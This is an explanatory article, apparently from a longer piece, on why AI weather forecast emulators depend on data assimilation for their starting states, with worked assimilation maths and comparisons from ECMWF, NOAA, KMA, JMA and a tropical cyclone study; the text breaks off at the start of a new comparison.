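# Why AI weather models need data assimilation to be used operationally

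## What a forecast emulator takes in and what data assimilation supplies

An AI weather model is a neural network, trained on decades of past weather, that predicts the future state of the atmosphere from its current state. The physics-based approach, numerical weather prediction (NWP), solves the equations of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Since late 2022, the best AI models have matched or beaten the leading NWP forecasts on most standard measures, and they run in seconds or minutes on a few processors. Both approaches need an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere before they can start a forecast.

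Weather centres make that estimate by data assimilation, because instruments alone do not supply it. Data assimilation combines new observations with a short earlier forecast and weights each according to its uncertainty. The result, called an analysis, gives values for temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities at every point of a grid that covers the globe at many heights. Dance (2025) points out that both physics-based and machine-learning forecasts start from an analysis.

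A model is in operational use when a weather centre runs it on a daily schedule for people who will act on the result. In research, the starting state is easy to get, because a scientist testing a model on 2018 weather can download a finished analysis for any hour of that year. An operational forecaster needs an analysis of this morning's weather within hours.

### The input of an emulator

An emulator is a neural network that has learned from past atmospheric states to compute the state some hours later. In symbols,

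x(t + Δt) = f(x(t)),

where x is a long list of numbers, one for every variable at every grid point, f is the network and Δt is the time step. To forecast further ahead, the user feeds the output back in as the next input. With a six-hour step, a ten-day forecast takes forty applications of f. Only the first of them uses any information about the real atmosphere on the day.

The contents of x differ from one emulator to another. FourCastNet, from the chip maker NVIDIA and several academic partners, uses 20 variables (Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022). Five describe the surface: two wind components at 10 metres, temperature at 2 metres, surface pressure and mean sea-level pressure. One is the total water vapour in the column of air. The other fourteen are winds, temperature, humidity and geopotential (in effect, the height of a surface of equal pressure) at a few levels between 1000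 and 50 hPa. Meteorologists use pressure to specify height, and 500 hPa corresponds to roughly five and a half kilometres.

Huawei's *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) has much more vertical detail, with five variables at each of 13 pressure levels. It also uses four surface variables and fixed maps of topography, land and sea, and soil type. Errors accumulate each time a network runs on its own output, so the team trained separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. A seven-day forecast then needs seven runs of the 24-hour network instead of 28 runs of the 6-hour one.

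Google DeepMind's GraphCast has the largest input. It needs two complete states to start, the current one and the one from six hours before, each with six atmospheric variables at 37 levels and five variables at the surface (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, *GraphCast*, 2022).

ClimaX, from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, is far coarser. In *ClimaX*, Nguyen, Brandstetter and colleagues (2023) present it as a foundation model, a large network first trained on broad data and then adapted to several tasks. Its weather input is six atmospheric variables at seven levels, three surface variables and three constant fields. For their forecasting tests, they adapted a separate copy to each target variable and each lead time, which is the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it is for.

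| Emulator | Variables per grid point | Grid (latitude × longitude) | Numbers in one input | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | 20 | 720 × 1440 | about 21 million | 6 hours |
| Pangu-Weather | 69, plus fixed maps | 721 × 1440 | about 72 million | 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours |
| GraphCast | 227, at two times | 721 × 1440 | about 471 million | 6 hours |
| ClimaX | 48, including constants | 32 × 64 or 128 × 256 | about 0.1 or 1.6 million | 6 hours to 1 month |

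These numbers all come from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), rather than directly from measurements. A reanalysis is a long series of analyses of past weather, all produced with the same assimilation system so that software upgrades do not cause jumps in the record. ERA5 gives hourly values on a quarter-degree grid, about 28 km at the equator. ECMWF produced it with a 2016 version of the IFS, its physics-based forecasting system.

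Training on ERA5 works the same way for each model. The developers give the network the ERA5 state for a past moment, compare its output with the ERA5 state some hours later, and adjust the network to reduce the difference. Everything FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather learned about the atmosphere came from this training. ClimaX is a partial exception, because Nguyen and colleagues first trained it on climate simulations from CMIP6, an international comparison of climate models, and used ERA5 only to adapt it to weather forecasting.

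An emulator therefore depends on assimilation for both its training data and its starting state. Papers on emulators are sometimes unclear about this. Bi and colleagues call their training data "observation data" in places, although they also explain that ERA5 blends observations with the output of a numerical model. Lam and colleagues state more plainly that machine-learning weather prediction "depends critically on large quantities of high-quality data, assimilated via NWP", and they do not regard GraphCast as a replacement for the older methods.

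A live forecast, unlike training, needs its data without delay. ECMWF publishes a first version of ERA5, called ERA5T, five days behind real time, and the fully validated version two to three months behind, according to ECMWF's *ERA5T reanalysis data now available for direct delivery to users* (2026). If a ten-day forecast started from the newest ERA5T state, its first five days would already have passed. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) puts the first instalments of ERA5's successor towards the end of 2027 and gives no figure yet for how far behind real time it will run. In practice, weather centres that run emulators start them from the analyses they already make for their physics-based models.

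A subtler difference between ERA5 and a live analysis is how far past the analysis time their observations extend. ERA5 assimilates observations in twelve-hour windows, from 21:00 to 09:00 UTC and from 09:00 to 21:00, so its state for midnight draws on measurements from as late as nine the next morning. The analysis behind HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution single forecast, uses observations from only up to three hours ahead. A test that starts an emulator from ERA5 at midnight and compares it with HRES therefore gives the emulator six extra hours of observations. Lam and colleagues avoided this by starting GraphCast at 06:00 and 18:00, when both products use observations up to three hours ahead. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a neural network for assimilation, reports that such mismatches can shift a model's apparent skill by 12 hours of lead time or more.

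### What the instruments deliver

Observations are very different in form from an ERA5 field. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ECMWF receives around 800 million observations a day and makes around 60 million available to its forecasting system after quality control. Most come from about 90 satellite instruments. Weather stations, balloon-borne radiosondes, aircraft, ships and buoys supply the rest, which also help to detect errors in the satellite data.

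Sixty million observations a day, spread evenly, come to 15 million for each six-hour period. A single GraphCast state has 236 million values, so there is about one observation for every sixteen unknowns. The observations are also unevenly distributed, with few surface stations over oceans, deserts and the polar regions. Satellites fill many of these gaps, but each passes over a given place at its own time rather than at the hour the grid represents.

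Many observations also don't measure the variables that an emulator takes in. Satellites measure radiation at various wavelengths, which different gases absorb and emit differently. Temperature and humidity have to be inferred from these measurements. The intensity recorded at one wavelength, called the radiance, depends on a deep layer of air, so a single radiance constrains a combination of many grid values without determining any one of them.

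Instruments age, sensors fail and radio interference corrupts signals. *Behind every forecast* (Dahoui, English and colleagues, 2026) reports that some problem affects the quality of the observations every week and sometimes every day. ECMWF's staff have to decide quickly whether to correct the affected data or leave it out. Much of the satellite data, even when sound, takes hours to reach the IFS.

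An emulator like FourCastNet cannot take any of this as input. Its first layer cuts a full 720 by 1440 grid into small square patches, and each patch needs values for all 20 variables. ClimaX can work on a single region, and Nguyen and colleagues tested it on North America alone, but the input was still a patch of complete ERA5 fields. A few experimental systems, such as the one in ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), do forecast from observations without an analysis, but they are a different kind of network from these emulators.

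### One assimilation cycle

Early forecasters tried to fill the grid by interpolating between observations, which fails wherever there are none nearby. Fisher (2015), in *Introduction to Data Assimilation*, credits Gilchrist and Cressman (1954) with the idea of solving this by using a previous numerical forecast as a preliminary estimate, and Bergthorsson and Döös (1955) with then correcting that estimate using statistical weights. Modern schemes still have this structure. Most global centres repeat the following sequence every six hours.

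1. **Background.** The centre takes the analysis from the previous cycle and runs its forecast model forward to the present. This short forecast is the background, x_b. It is complete and physically consistent, and it carries information from earlier observations into places that have no new ones.
2. **Observation operator.** For each new measurement, a function h computes what the instrument would read if the background were exactly right. For a thermometer, h interpolates between the nearest grid points. For a satellite, h has to calculate the radiation that would leave the top of the atmosphere, which is harder and more prone to error.
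3. **Departures.** The scheme subtracts these computed readings from the real ones, y. The differences, y − h(x_b), contain whatever is new in the observations. Very large ones often point to a faulty instrument, so the centre also uses them for quality control.
4. **Weighting.** The scheme converts the departures into corrections on the grid, according to how uncertain the background and the observations are.
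5. **Analysis.** Background plus corrections gives the analysis, x_a. The main forecast starts from it, and so does the short forecast that will be the background for the next cycle.

The second step lets the scheme use radiances without first converting them to temperatures. The scheme computes radiances from a full state, which is easier, and compares them with the observed radiances.

When the observation operator is linear it can be written as a matrix H, and the fourth and fifth steps become one equation, which University of Reading (2024) teaching notes set out as the basis of many methods:

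x_a = x_b + K (y − H x_b), with K = B Hᵀ (H B Hᵀ + R)⁻¹.

K is the gain. R is the observation error covariance, a matrix that gives the size of the observation errors and how they are correlated. B, the background error covariance, is the equivalent matrix for errors in the background. The formula assumes that both kinds of error average to zero and follow a normal distribution.

Suppose the background temperature at one location is 20 degrees, with an error variance of 4, and a thermometer there reads 22 degrees, with an error variance of 1. Here H is 1, so the gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8 and the analysis is 20 + 0.8 × (22 − 20) = 21.6 degrees, closer to the more reliable thermometer reading. *Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2018) gives the analysis error variance in matrix form as (I − KH)B, which here is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8. The analysis is therefore more accurate than either the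 background or the thermometer reading, even though the background was a rather poor forecast.

B has to be a matrix because it also holds the covariances between errors in different places. If a second town has no thermometer, its background might be 18 degrees, again with variance 4. When the background is too cold in the first town, it tends to be too cold in the second as well, and the covariance between the two errors is 2. The gain for the second town is then 2 / (4 + 1) = 0.4, so its temperature rises by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 degrees, to 18.8, and its error variance falls from 4 to 3.2. The second town can be corrected without an instrument because B contains this covariance. The same mechanism works between variables, so a pressure reading can adjust the wind, and it allows 15 million observations to constrain 236 million values.

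A wrong B can make the analysis less accurate than the thermometer alone. If the scheme assumes a background variance of 1 in the first town when the true value is 4, it gives the forecast too much weight. The gain drops to 0.5 and the analysis is 21 degrees. The scheme computes an error variance of 0.5 for this analysis, but the true value is 0.5² × 4 + 0.5² × 1 = 1.25, compared with 1 for the thermometer.

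Nobody can write out B for a real atmosphere. With 236 million values per state, it would have about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ entries, and the errors it describes cannot be observed because the true state is unknown. The main families of assimilation methods differ largely in how they work around these two problems.

Three-dimensional variational assimilation (3D-Var) treats all observations as if they belonged to one moment and uses a B that stays the same from cycle to cycle. It searches for the state x that minimises

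J(x) = ½ (x − x_b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − x_b) + ½ (y − h(x))ᵀ R⁻¹ (y − h(x)).

The first term penalises distance from the background and the second, distance from the observations. *Controlling instabilities along a 3DVar analysis cycle* (2008) notes that for a linear operator the minimum is the same x_a as before, so minimising J with the thermometer's numbers gives 21.6 again. The weakness is that B is fixed, while errors in the background are larger and differently shaped around a deepening storm than in a calm high-pressure area.

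Four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var) adjusts the state at the start of a time window until the forecast model's trajectory fits all the observations in the window as closely as possible, each at its own time. This takes many runs of the model and of its adjoint, a companion program that traces the effect of a change backwards in time. ECMWF uses 4D-Var for both its live analyses and ERA5. Gupta and colleagues put assimilation at roughly 40 percent of ECMWF's operational computing, or about 5,000 node-hours a day. Producing the forecast with a faster emulator does not reduce the computing needed for assimilation.

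The ensemble Kalman filter (EnKF) runs many slightly different forecasts side by side and estimates B afresh in each cycle from the way they spread apart. Kotsuki, Shiraishi and Okazaki (2025), in *Ensemble data assimilation to diagnose AI-based weather prediction models*, write the estimate as

B ≈ δX δXᵀ / (m − 1),

where m is the number of forecasts and each column of δX is the difference between one forecast and the average of them all. If the members that are too warm in one town are also too warm in the next, the covariance appears without anyone having to specify it. A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate, though, and large ensembles of a physics-based model are costly. Emulators are attractive here because an extra member costs so little. They are attractive for 4D-Var too, since neural network software computes derivatives automatically and the adjoint comes for free.

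An emulator's spread and derivatives may not be good enough for data assimilation. The EnKF works only if the forecasts diverge about as fast as real forecast errors grow. Kotsuki and colleagues found that small differences grew less in ClimaX than in physics-based models. Unless it is corrected, a B computed from such an ensemble is too small, so the gain gives the forecast too much weight, as in the thermometer example.

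### How an error in the starting state grows

The atmosphere is chaotic, so two nearly identical states drift apart, at first exponentially. Gupta and colleagues express the consequence for forecasts as

‖δx(t)‖ ≈ ‖δx(0)‖ e^((λ + δλ) t).

The left side is the size of the forecast error at lead time t, and ‖δx(0)‖ is the size of the error in the starting state. The rate λ is a property of the atmosphere, and the extra rate δλ comes from faults in the forecast model. Forecasters cannot change λ, so they can improve a forecast only by improving the model or the starting state.

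In the atmosphere, errors grow at a rate λ that roughly doubles them every day. If the error in the starting state is halved, it takes about a day to grow back to its old initial size, so a five-day forecast becomes about as accurate as a four-day forecast used to be. Multiplying the initial error by a factor r gains log₂(1/r) days. Cutting it by 20 percent (r = 0.8) gains 0.32 days, or about eight hours.

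Gupta and colleagues estimate that a gain of 24 hours is worth about a decade of traditional model development, so even eight hours matters. They also argue that more of the remaining improvement now has to come from the starting state, because emulators have already reduced δλ and each further reduction is harder to get.

By the same arithmetic, a centre that skipped assimilation for a day and started from yesterday's forecast would begin with twice the error and lose a day of useful range. A forecast started from five-day-old ERA5T data would go through five doublings before it reached the present, multiplying its initial error by 32. The true factor would be smaller, because errors grow exponentially only while they are small compared with the ordinary differences between one day's weather and another's. They then level off, and the forecast is no better than a random day from the same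 season.

The relation describes error averaged over the globe, and a forecast can improve on that average while still starting an important storm in the wrong place. Developers can also lower the measured error without improving either the model or the starting state. A network trained to minimise squared error over several days tends to blur its output at long lead times, because squared error penalises a smooth field less than a sharp one with slightly displaced features. Gupta and colleagues treat this as an artificial reduction of δλ. A blurred forecast can score better at day seven than a sharp one from a more accurate analysis, so the effect of the starting state is usually easier to see in the first few days.

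## Weather centres that start emulators from their existing analyses

A weather centre adds an emulator by converting its existing analysis to the emulator's grid and variables, then running the network from the converted analysis. ECMWF and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) both do this. According to ECMWF's *Annual Seminar 2026* (2026), data assimilation still underpins all operational forecasting, including forecasts from data-driven models.

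### What ECMWF and NOAA run

ECMWF's emulator is the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). The centre ran it experimentally four times a day from October 2023 and made it operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). The ensemble version followed in July 2025, according to ECMWF's *Integrated Forecasting System*. ECMWF replaced both with version 2 on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026).

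The physics-based IFS runs alongside the AIFS and supplies its starting state. ECMWF starts the ensemble version of the AIFS from the initial state of the IFS control forecast (the ensemble member without added perturbations), interpolated to a grid of about 31 km. The developers did not train this version directly on observations, so observations influenced its training only through data assimilation.

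AIGFS, one of three systems NOAA introduced in December 2025, is a version of GraphCast. According to NOAA's *Change Log*, its staff trained the model further with analyses from the Global Data Assimilation System (GDAS), which also provides analyses for NOAA's physics-based model, the GFS. An earlier experimental version, listed in the AWS open-data registry, takes two successive GDAS analyses as input.

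AIGEFS is an ensemble of 31 forecasts that starts from the states of NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS. Frolov, Wang and colleagues describe a demonstration version in *NOAA’s Project EAGLE to Accelerate AI Weather Prediction Advances*. Its developers saved the network at several points in its training and used the copies as ensemble members, so the members differ in their networks as well as in their starting states. HGEFS pools the 31 AIGEFS forecasts with 31 from GEFS, and NOAA's *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification* reports that the combination consistently beats either ensemble alone.

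| System | Operational since | Forecast model | Starting state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS Single | February 2025 | ECMWF's own network | IFS analysis |
| AIFS ENS | July 2025 | Ensemble version of AIFS | State of the IFS control forecast |
| AIGFS | December 2025 | GraphCast with further training | GFS analysis, from GDAS |
| AIGEFS | December 2025 | 31 forecasts with GraphCast | GEFS starting states |
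| HGEFS | December 2025 | AIGEFS and GEFS together | GEFS starting states |

ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026) reports that a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes 40 minutes. It also reports that AIGEFS needs 9 percent of the computing power of GEFS and extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours. But AIGEFS cannot fully replace GEFS, because it needs GEFS's starting states.

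### One emulator, several analyses

Some centres have run the same emulator from more than one analysis, which shows how much the starting state matters. Since 2024, the Korea Meteorological Administration (KMA) has run GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet from the analyses of three models: its own Korean Integrated Model (KIM), the British Unified Model and ECMWF's model.

Shin, Choi and Park (2026), in *Operational Application and Performance Evaluation of AI-based Weather Prediction Models*, report that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather generally beat a physics-based model when both start from the same state. The AI forecasts also beat ECMWF's physics-based forecast when they started from ECMWF analyses, but not when they started from KIM analyses.

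Shin and colleagues conclude that KMA has to keep improving its physics-based system, because the emulators depend on the analyses that system produces. They also suggest a second explanation. All three emulators were trained on ECMWF's ERA5, so an ECMWF analysis resembles their training data more closely than a KMA analysis does. KMA's comparison can't separate the two effects.

A better analysis does not correct every error in an emulator's forecasts. In KMA's experience the emulators underestimate the intensity of heavy summer rain, and Shin and colleagues recommend correcting their output afterwards. A Japanese case suggests that the network is the cause. *AI気象モデルの利用可能性調査* (2025), a study by the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) of whether it could use AI weather models, compares two three-day forecasts of heavy rain in northern Japan in July 2023, one from GraphCast and one from JMA's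 physics-based model, the GSM. Both started from the same analysis. GraphCast predicted more than 20 mm in six hours but nowhere more than 50 mm, and its peak was weaker than the GSM's. JMA attributes such weak peaks to ERA5, whose rainfall comes from a model with a grid of about 30 km, and to the smoothing caused by training on squared error.

NOAA instead compared starting states by asking people to judge the forecasts. It did this in the 2025 spring experiment at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in Norman, Oklahoma, which tries out new forecasting tools. The experiment ran from 28 April to 30 May (Clark, Jirak and colleagues, *Spring Forecasting Experiment 2025*, 2025). *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators*, by Harrison, Supinie and colleagues, describes the part that dealt with emulators. Participants rated forecasts for the seventh day ahead on a web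 page that hid the models' names. Some forecasts started from GFS states and others from ECMWF states, and participants compared each forecast with the analysis from the centre that had supplied its starting state.

Participants also compared the two GraphCast forecasts directly. They found that the one from ECMWF states placed large-scale weather features more accurately and came closer to their true strength. From GFS states, GraphCast tended to make the jet streams too weak, which lowered its rating somewhat. The wider rankings went the same way:

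- **From GFS states**, Pangu-Weather came first. Every emulator except Microsoft's Aurora, which produced very smooth fields and weak winds, rated above the operational GFS.
- **From ECMWF states**, AIFS came first, and most emulators rated about level with ECMWF's physics-based forecast.
- **Overall**, forecasts from ECMWF states received higher ratings than forecasts from GFS states.

Hiding the names kept participants' opinions of particular models from affecting the ratings. Using two reference analyses is a weakness, because a forecast's rating could depend on which analysis was treated as the truth. Like KMA's results, the experiment also does not show whether ECMWF states helped GraphCast because they were more accurate or because they were closer to its training data.

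### Training on one analysis and forecasting from another

ERA5 and an operational analysis of the same hour are different estimates of the atmosphere. The operational analysis uses fewer late-arriving observations, and its forecast model may have different physics, terrain and methods of calculating temperature near the ground.

These differences can persist in the same places day after day. ERA5 and the GSM analysis give different surface temperatures over high ground such as the Tibetan Plateau. When JMA started GraphCast from a GSM analysis, the forecast soon moved towards the temperatures typical of ERA5. It then had a large cold error near the Himalayas relative to the GSM analysis, although the weather had not caused the change.

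Developers reduce this mismatch by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished network on a smaller set of new data. In place of the ERA5 states they can use a, the sequence of operational analyses, and adjust the network f so that

f(a(t)) ≈ a(t + Δt).

A network fine-tuned on a centre's own analyses learns to start from one analysis and predict the next. Google DeepMind fine-tuned a version of GraphCast on ECMWF's HRES data for 2016–2021, and NOAA then adapted that version to GDAS, according to *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024). JMA tried the method on a small scale, using two years of GSM analyses. The 1,000 training steps took about 35 hours on one graphics processor, and the temperature error over the Himalayas shrank considerably in JMA's test case.

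*GFS-Powered Machine Learning Weather Prediction* (Tabas, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates NOAA's fine-tuned GraphCast on 730 forecasts from 2023. At day ten, the model's error in 500 hPa geopotential was about 10 percent lower than the GFS's, but over the first two days it was less accurate than the GFS for several variables. Tabas and colleagues suggest this was because their training favoured long lead times and because less than two years of GDAS data was too little to remove the "initial shock" of an unfamiliar analysis.

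Fine-tuning fits the emulator to one version of the assimilation system, and centres keep changing those systems. The first operational AIFS sometimes produced patches of unphysical rain far from any real weather system. Its developers nicknamed these patches "rain pox". ECMWF (2026) traced them partly to a new IFS version that had changed the soil moisture in the starting state. A corrected AIFS followed on 27 August 2025.

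Before the next IFS upgrade, Cycle 50r1, ECMWF tested its effect on five emulators by starting them from both the old analysis and the new one over two months in early 2026 (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). The upgrade made the physics-based forecasts more accurate, but none of the emulators improved overall. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as before, while GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS 1.1, the three that their developers had fine-tuned, became worse.

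This result helps answer the question KMA's comparison left open. If only the accuracy of the analysis mattered, a better analysis should have improved the emulators too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the upgrade changed both the IFS forecast model and its analysis, and some of the improvement in the physics-based forecasts must have come from the model. But it does show that an analysis can suit its own physics-based model and still be a poor starting point for a network trained on an earlier version.

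JMA's results fit this pattern. When started from GSM analyses, Pangu-Weather did well, but GraphCast was less accurate than the GSM for many variables. Pangu-Weather was trained only on ERA5, whereas this version of GraphCast was also fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses. The two networks also differ in design, so fine-tuning may not fully explain the difference in their results.

*Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that errors in 2-metre temperature rose by up to 20 percent when the first AIFS started from the new analysis. ECMWF's remedy was more fine-tuning, but it had only about five months of trial analyses from the new system, covering mid-May to September and December 2024. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of using them. When the final round of training used only the new analyses, the network either overfitted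 or learned too little, depending on the size of the training steps. Mixing them with seven years of older operational analyses worked better and produced AIFS version 2.

Clare and colleagues report that version 2 no longer loses accuracy from the new analysis, apart from a small effect on Arctic 2-metre temperature. Chantry and colleagues report a much larger effect in the Arctic, where version 2's errors were up to 30 percent larger than version 1.1's when each version was scored against the analysis it started from. Part of that increase may come from scoring the versions against different analyses, since the degradation is less evident against observations. Cycle 50r1 also changed how the IFS represents snow on sea ice, which changed the temperature just above the surface, and the trial data included only one winter month.

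ECMWF expects to repeat this work. In its plans from 2026, it describes an AIFS upgrade as "highly probable" whenever the IFS changes, because those changes affect the initial conditions. It has also stopped running the outside emulators in real time, partly because GraphCast and Aurora became less accurate with the new analysis.

### The cost and the delay

The estimate that assimilation takes roughly 40 percent of ECMWF's operational computing goes back to Buizza, Alonso Balmaseda and colleagues (2018), in *The development and evaluation process followed at ECMWF to upgrade the IFS*. Their breakdown comes to about 13,200 node-hours a day, where one node-hour is one node of the supercomputer running for an hour. The main items group as follows:

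| Work | Node-hours a day | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 25 parallel assimilations | 4,626 | 35% |
| High-resolution analyses | 847 | 6% |
| High-resolution and ensemble forecasts | 6,240 | 47% |
| Short forecasts between analyses, and production of output | 1,484 | 11% |

Most of the computing for assimilation goes to the ensemble of 25, which estimates the background errors for the main analysis and helps create the different starting states of the ensemble forecast. The single analysis that starts an emulator takes less computing by itself, but it relies on those error estimates.

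The figures are old, and they leave out the 06:00 and 18:00 UTC runs and much of the processing of observations. The daily totals for the high-resolution analyses are also lower than the listed run times and node counts imply. Recalculating those totals from the run times and node counts would raise assimilation's share to about half.

If emulators replaced all the high-resolution and ensemble forecasts in this breakdown, the centre would save a little under half of its computing, and assimilation would account for nearly four-fifths of what remained. ECMWF and NOAA still run their physics-based models, so at present they would have to run assimilation with or without emulators. The computing that assimilation requires matters more to a centre that hopes to give up physics-based forecasting altogether.

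An emulator also can't start until its analysis is ready. The forecasting company WeatherBELL scheduled products from the midnight UTC run of the AIFS ensemble for between 05:45 and 06:45 (*ECMWF AIFS Ensemble v1 Release and More*, 2025). Much of that delay comes from waiting for data, because the live midnight analysis uses observations up to 03:00. In the 2018 breakdown, computing the analysis took another 46 minutes. Even HealDA, a neural network that produces a starting state in under a second, uses observations from up to three hours after the analysis time.

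The six-hourly schedule adds to the wait. An observation made at 04:00 UTC is too late for the midnight analysis, so it goes into the 06:00 one. WeatherBELL's products from that run were due between 11:30 and 12:30, about eight hours after the measurement. Running the emulator more often would not help, because it would have no newer analysis to start from.

### What centres would lose without it

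Assimilation checks the observations before they affect an emulator. One important check is for bias, a persistent error in one direction, which the gain formula does not allow for. An instrument that always reads half a degree too warm would shift every analysis towards warmer temperatures. The centre can detect this offset by averaging the difference between the instrument's readings and the background over several weeks, and can then subtract it. A fault in the forecast model can produce the same kind of difference, so staff need independent instruments such as radiosondes to tell which is wrong.

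The same comparisons let staff monitor instruments for sudden failures and gradual decline. If a satellite stops transmitting, the assimilation system loses some information, but the emulator still receives a complete grid in its usual format, so developers don't have to retrain it for each change in the observing network.

This protection takes a lot of skilled work. Gupta and colleagues point out that specialists have to set error estimates, bias corrections and quality rules for each new sensor, and that tuning them for operational use is slow. They see this as a reason to replace conventional assimilation with a network that learns directly from observations. Such a network would still need to detect faulty instruments, and a centre would need to know when the network had missed one.

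Assimilation also helps governments decide which instruments to pay for. A new satellite can cost billions of pounds, and Dance explains that scientists inform these decisions by estimating how much each type of observation improves physics-based forecasts. It is still unclear how to make the same estimate for machine-learning models, because observations affect both their training and their starting states. A centre with a conventional system can at least test the effect on starting states by running the same emulator from two analyses, one made with an instrument's data and one without.

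## Tropical cyclone forecasts from the same emulator and different starting states

KMA's comparison did not show whether ECMWF's analyses help an emulator because they are more accurate or because they resemble ERA5. Tropical cyclone forecasts allow a more detailed test. Forecasters judge them separately on track, the path of the storm's centre, and on intensity, usually measured as the strongest wind near the surface or the lowest pressure at the centre. The starting state affects track much more than intensity in most emulators.

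### Why track and intensity behave differently

A cyclone drifts with the winds around it. Meteorologists call the average of these winds the steering flow. Li, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Tropical Cyclone Track Forecast Skill Through Assimilating Target Observation*, calculate it over a circle 1,000 km in radius. On a quarter-degree grid, that circle holds about 4,000 points at each level, so unrelated errors at single points largely cancel out in the average. The track depends on large features such as the subtropical high, a belt of high pressure, and many typhoons move along its edge. Emulators predict features of this size well.

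Intensity depends on a much smaller region. Moist air flows inwards near the sea surface, rises in a ring of cloud around the eye and releases heat as its vapour condenses. The heat lowers the pressure at the centre, which strengthens the winds and draws in more moist air. The strongest winds often lie only a few tens of kilometres from the centre, where a 28 km grid has one or two points. Averaging over a grid cell of that size weakens the peak wind that forecasters want to predict.

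An error in a cyclone's intensity can also cause an error in its track, because a strong cyclone extends higher than a weak one and is steered by winds through a deeper layer.

### One emulator and three analyses

The Guangdong Meteorological Observatory in southern China has run Pangu-Weather operationally since May 2023. *Comparison of AI and NWP Models in Operational Severe Weather Forecasting* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares Pangu-Weather forecasts from three starting states for 13 northwest Pacific storms between May and October 2023, all with winds of at least 17 m/s. The team ran the model twice a day from ECMWF's live analysis, from the GFS analysis and from ERA5, which was not available in time for live forecasting. They compared the results with IFS and GFS forecasts, and checked all the forecasts against the positions and winds that the China Meteorological Administration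 issued in real time.

The mean track errors, in kilometres, were:

| Lead time | IFS | GFS | Pangu-Weather from ECMWF analysis | Pangu-Weather from ERA5 | Pangu-Weather from GFS analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 37 | 45 | 42 | 43 | 59 |
| 24 hours | 50 | 59 | 50 | 55 | 73 |
| 48 hours | 96 | 100 | 87 | 85 | 108 |
| 72 hours | 150 | 153 | 136 | 138 | 160 |
| 96 hours | 224 | 214 | 188 | 199 | 247 |
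| 120 hours | 325 | 314 | 299 | 283 | 362 |

When started from the ECMWF analysis, Pangu-Weather was less accurate than the IFS at 12 hours, equally accurate at 24 and more accurate from 36 hours onwards. Its largest advantage was 16 percent, at 96 hours. The IFS had the smaller median error up to 60 hours, so Pangu-Weather's advantage in the shorter forecasts came mainly from making fewer large errors.

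Changing the analysis affected the mean error more than changing the model did at every lead time in the study. At 96 hours, replacing the IFS with Pangu-Weather while keeping ECMWF's analysis reduced the mean error by 36 km. Giving Pangu-Weather the GFS analysis instead of ECMWF's increased it by 59 km.

Shi and colleagues suggest that better starting states may explain much of Pangu-Weather's skill at forecasting tracks. They compared the ECMWF and GFS analyses with balloon measurements over mainland China, and ECMWF's matched them better. But the physics-based forecasts don't fully fit this explanation. The GFS, started from its own analysis, came within 9 percent of the IFS from 36 to 84 hours and was slightly better from 96 hours. Pangu-Weather, started from GFS states, was worse than the GFS at every lead time. If an inaccurate GFS analysis were the only problem, the GFS forecasts should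 have been less accurate too. Part of Pangu-Weather's loss of skill may therefore come from the difference between GFS states and the ERA5 states it was trained on, a possibility Shi and colleagues also raise.

Thirteen storms from one season make a small sample. Server and network failures kept two more typhoons out of the study, and an unreliable download link interrupted some runs started from GFS states, so the columns may not cover exactly the same forecasts.

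The mean intensity errors, measured in metres per second of maximum wind, look quite different:

| Lead time | IFS | GFS | Pangu-Weather from ECMWF analysis | Pangu-Weather from ERA5 | Pangu-Weather from GFS analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 9.7 | 6.0 | 13.8 | 13.7 | 13.0 |
| 24 hours | 9.5 | 6.1 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 14.0 |
| 48 hours | 9.4 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 |
| 72 hours | 10.0 | 7.8 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.2 |
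| 120 hours | 10.5 | 9.0 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 16.9 |

The intensity errors of the three sets of Pangu-Weather forecasts never differ by more than 0.8 m/s, and all are at least 6 m/s larger than those of the GFS. Most of the error is already present after 12 hours. Starting from the GFS analysis gave Pangu-Weather its worst tracks but slightly smaller intensity errors than the other two starting states at nearly every lead time.

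Shi and colleagues give two reasons for this insensitivity. First, converting ECMWF's surface analysis from its tenth-of-a-degree grid to Pangu-Weather's quarter-degree grid removes detail from the storm's core, however accurate that detail was. Second, networks of this kind tend to predict values close to the average. The grid can't be the whole explanation, because Pangu-Weather's strongest 925 hPa winds in Typhoon Mawar were about 10 m/s weaker than those in ERA5, which has the same grid.

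### One analysis and two models

*Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Predictions in the Western North Pacific Basin* (Yamaguchi, Ikuta and colleagues, 2025) compares Pangu-Weather with the GSM, JMA's physics-based model, for all 64 named storms in the western North Pacific from 2021 to 2023. Both models started from the same JMA analyses.

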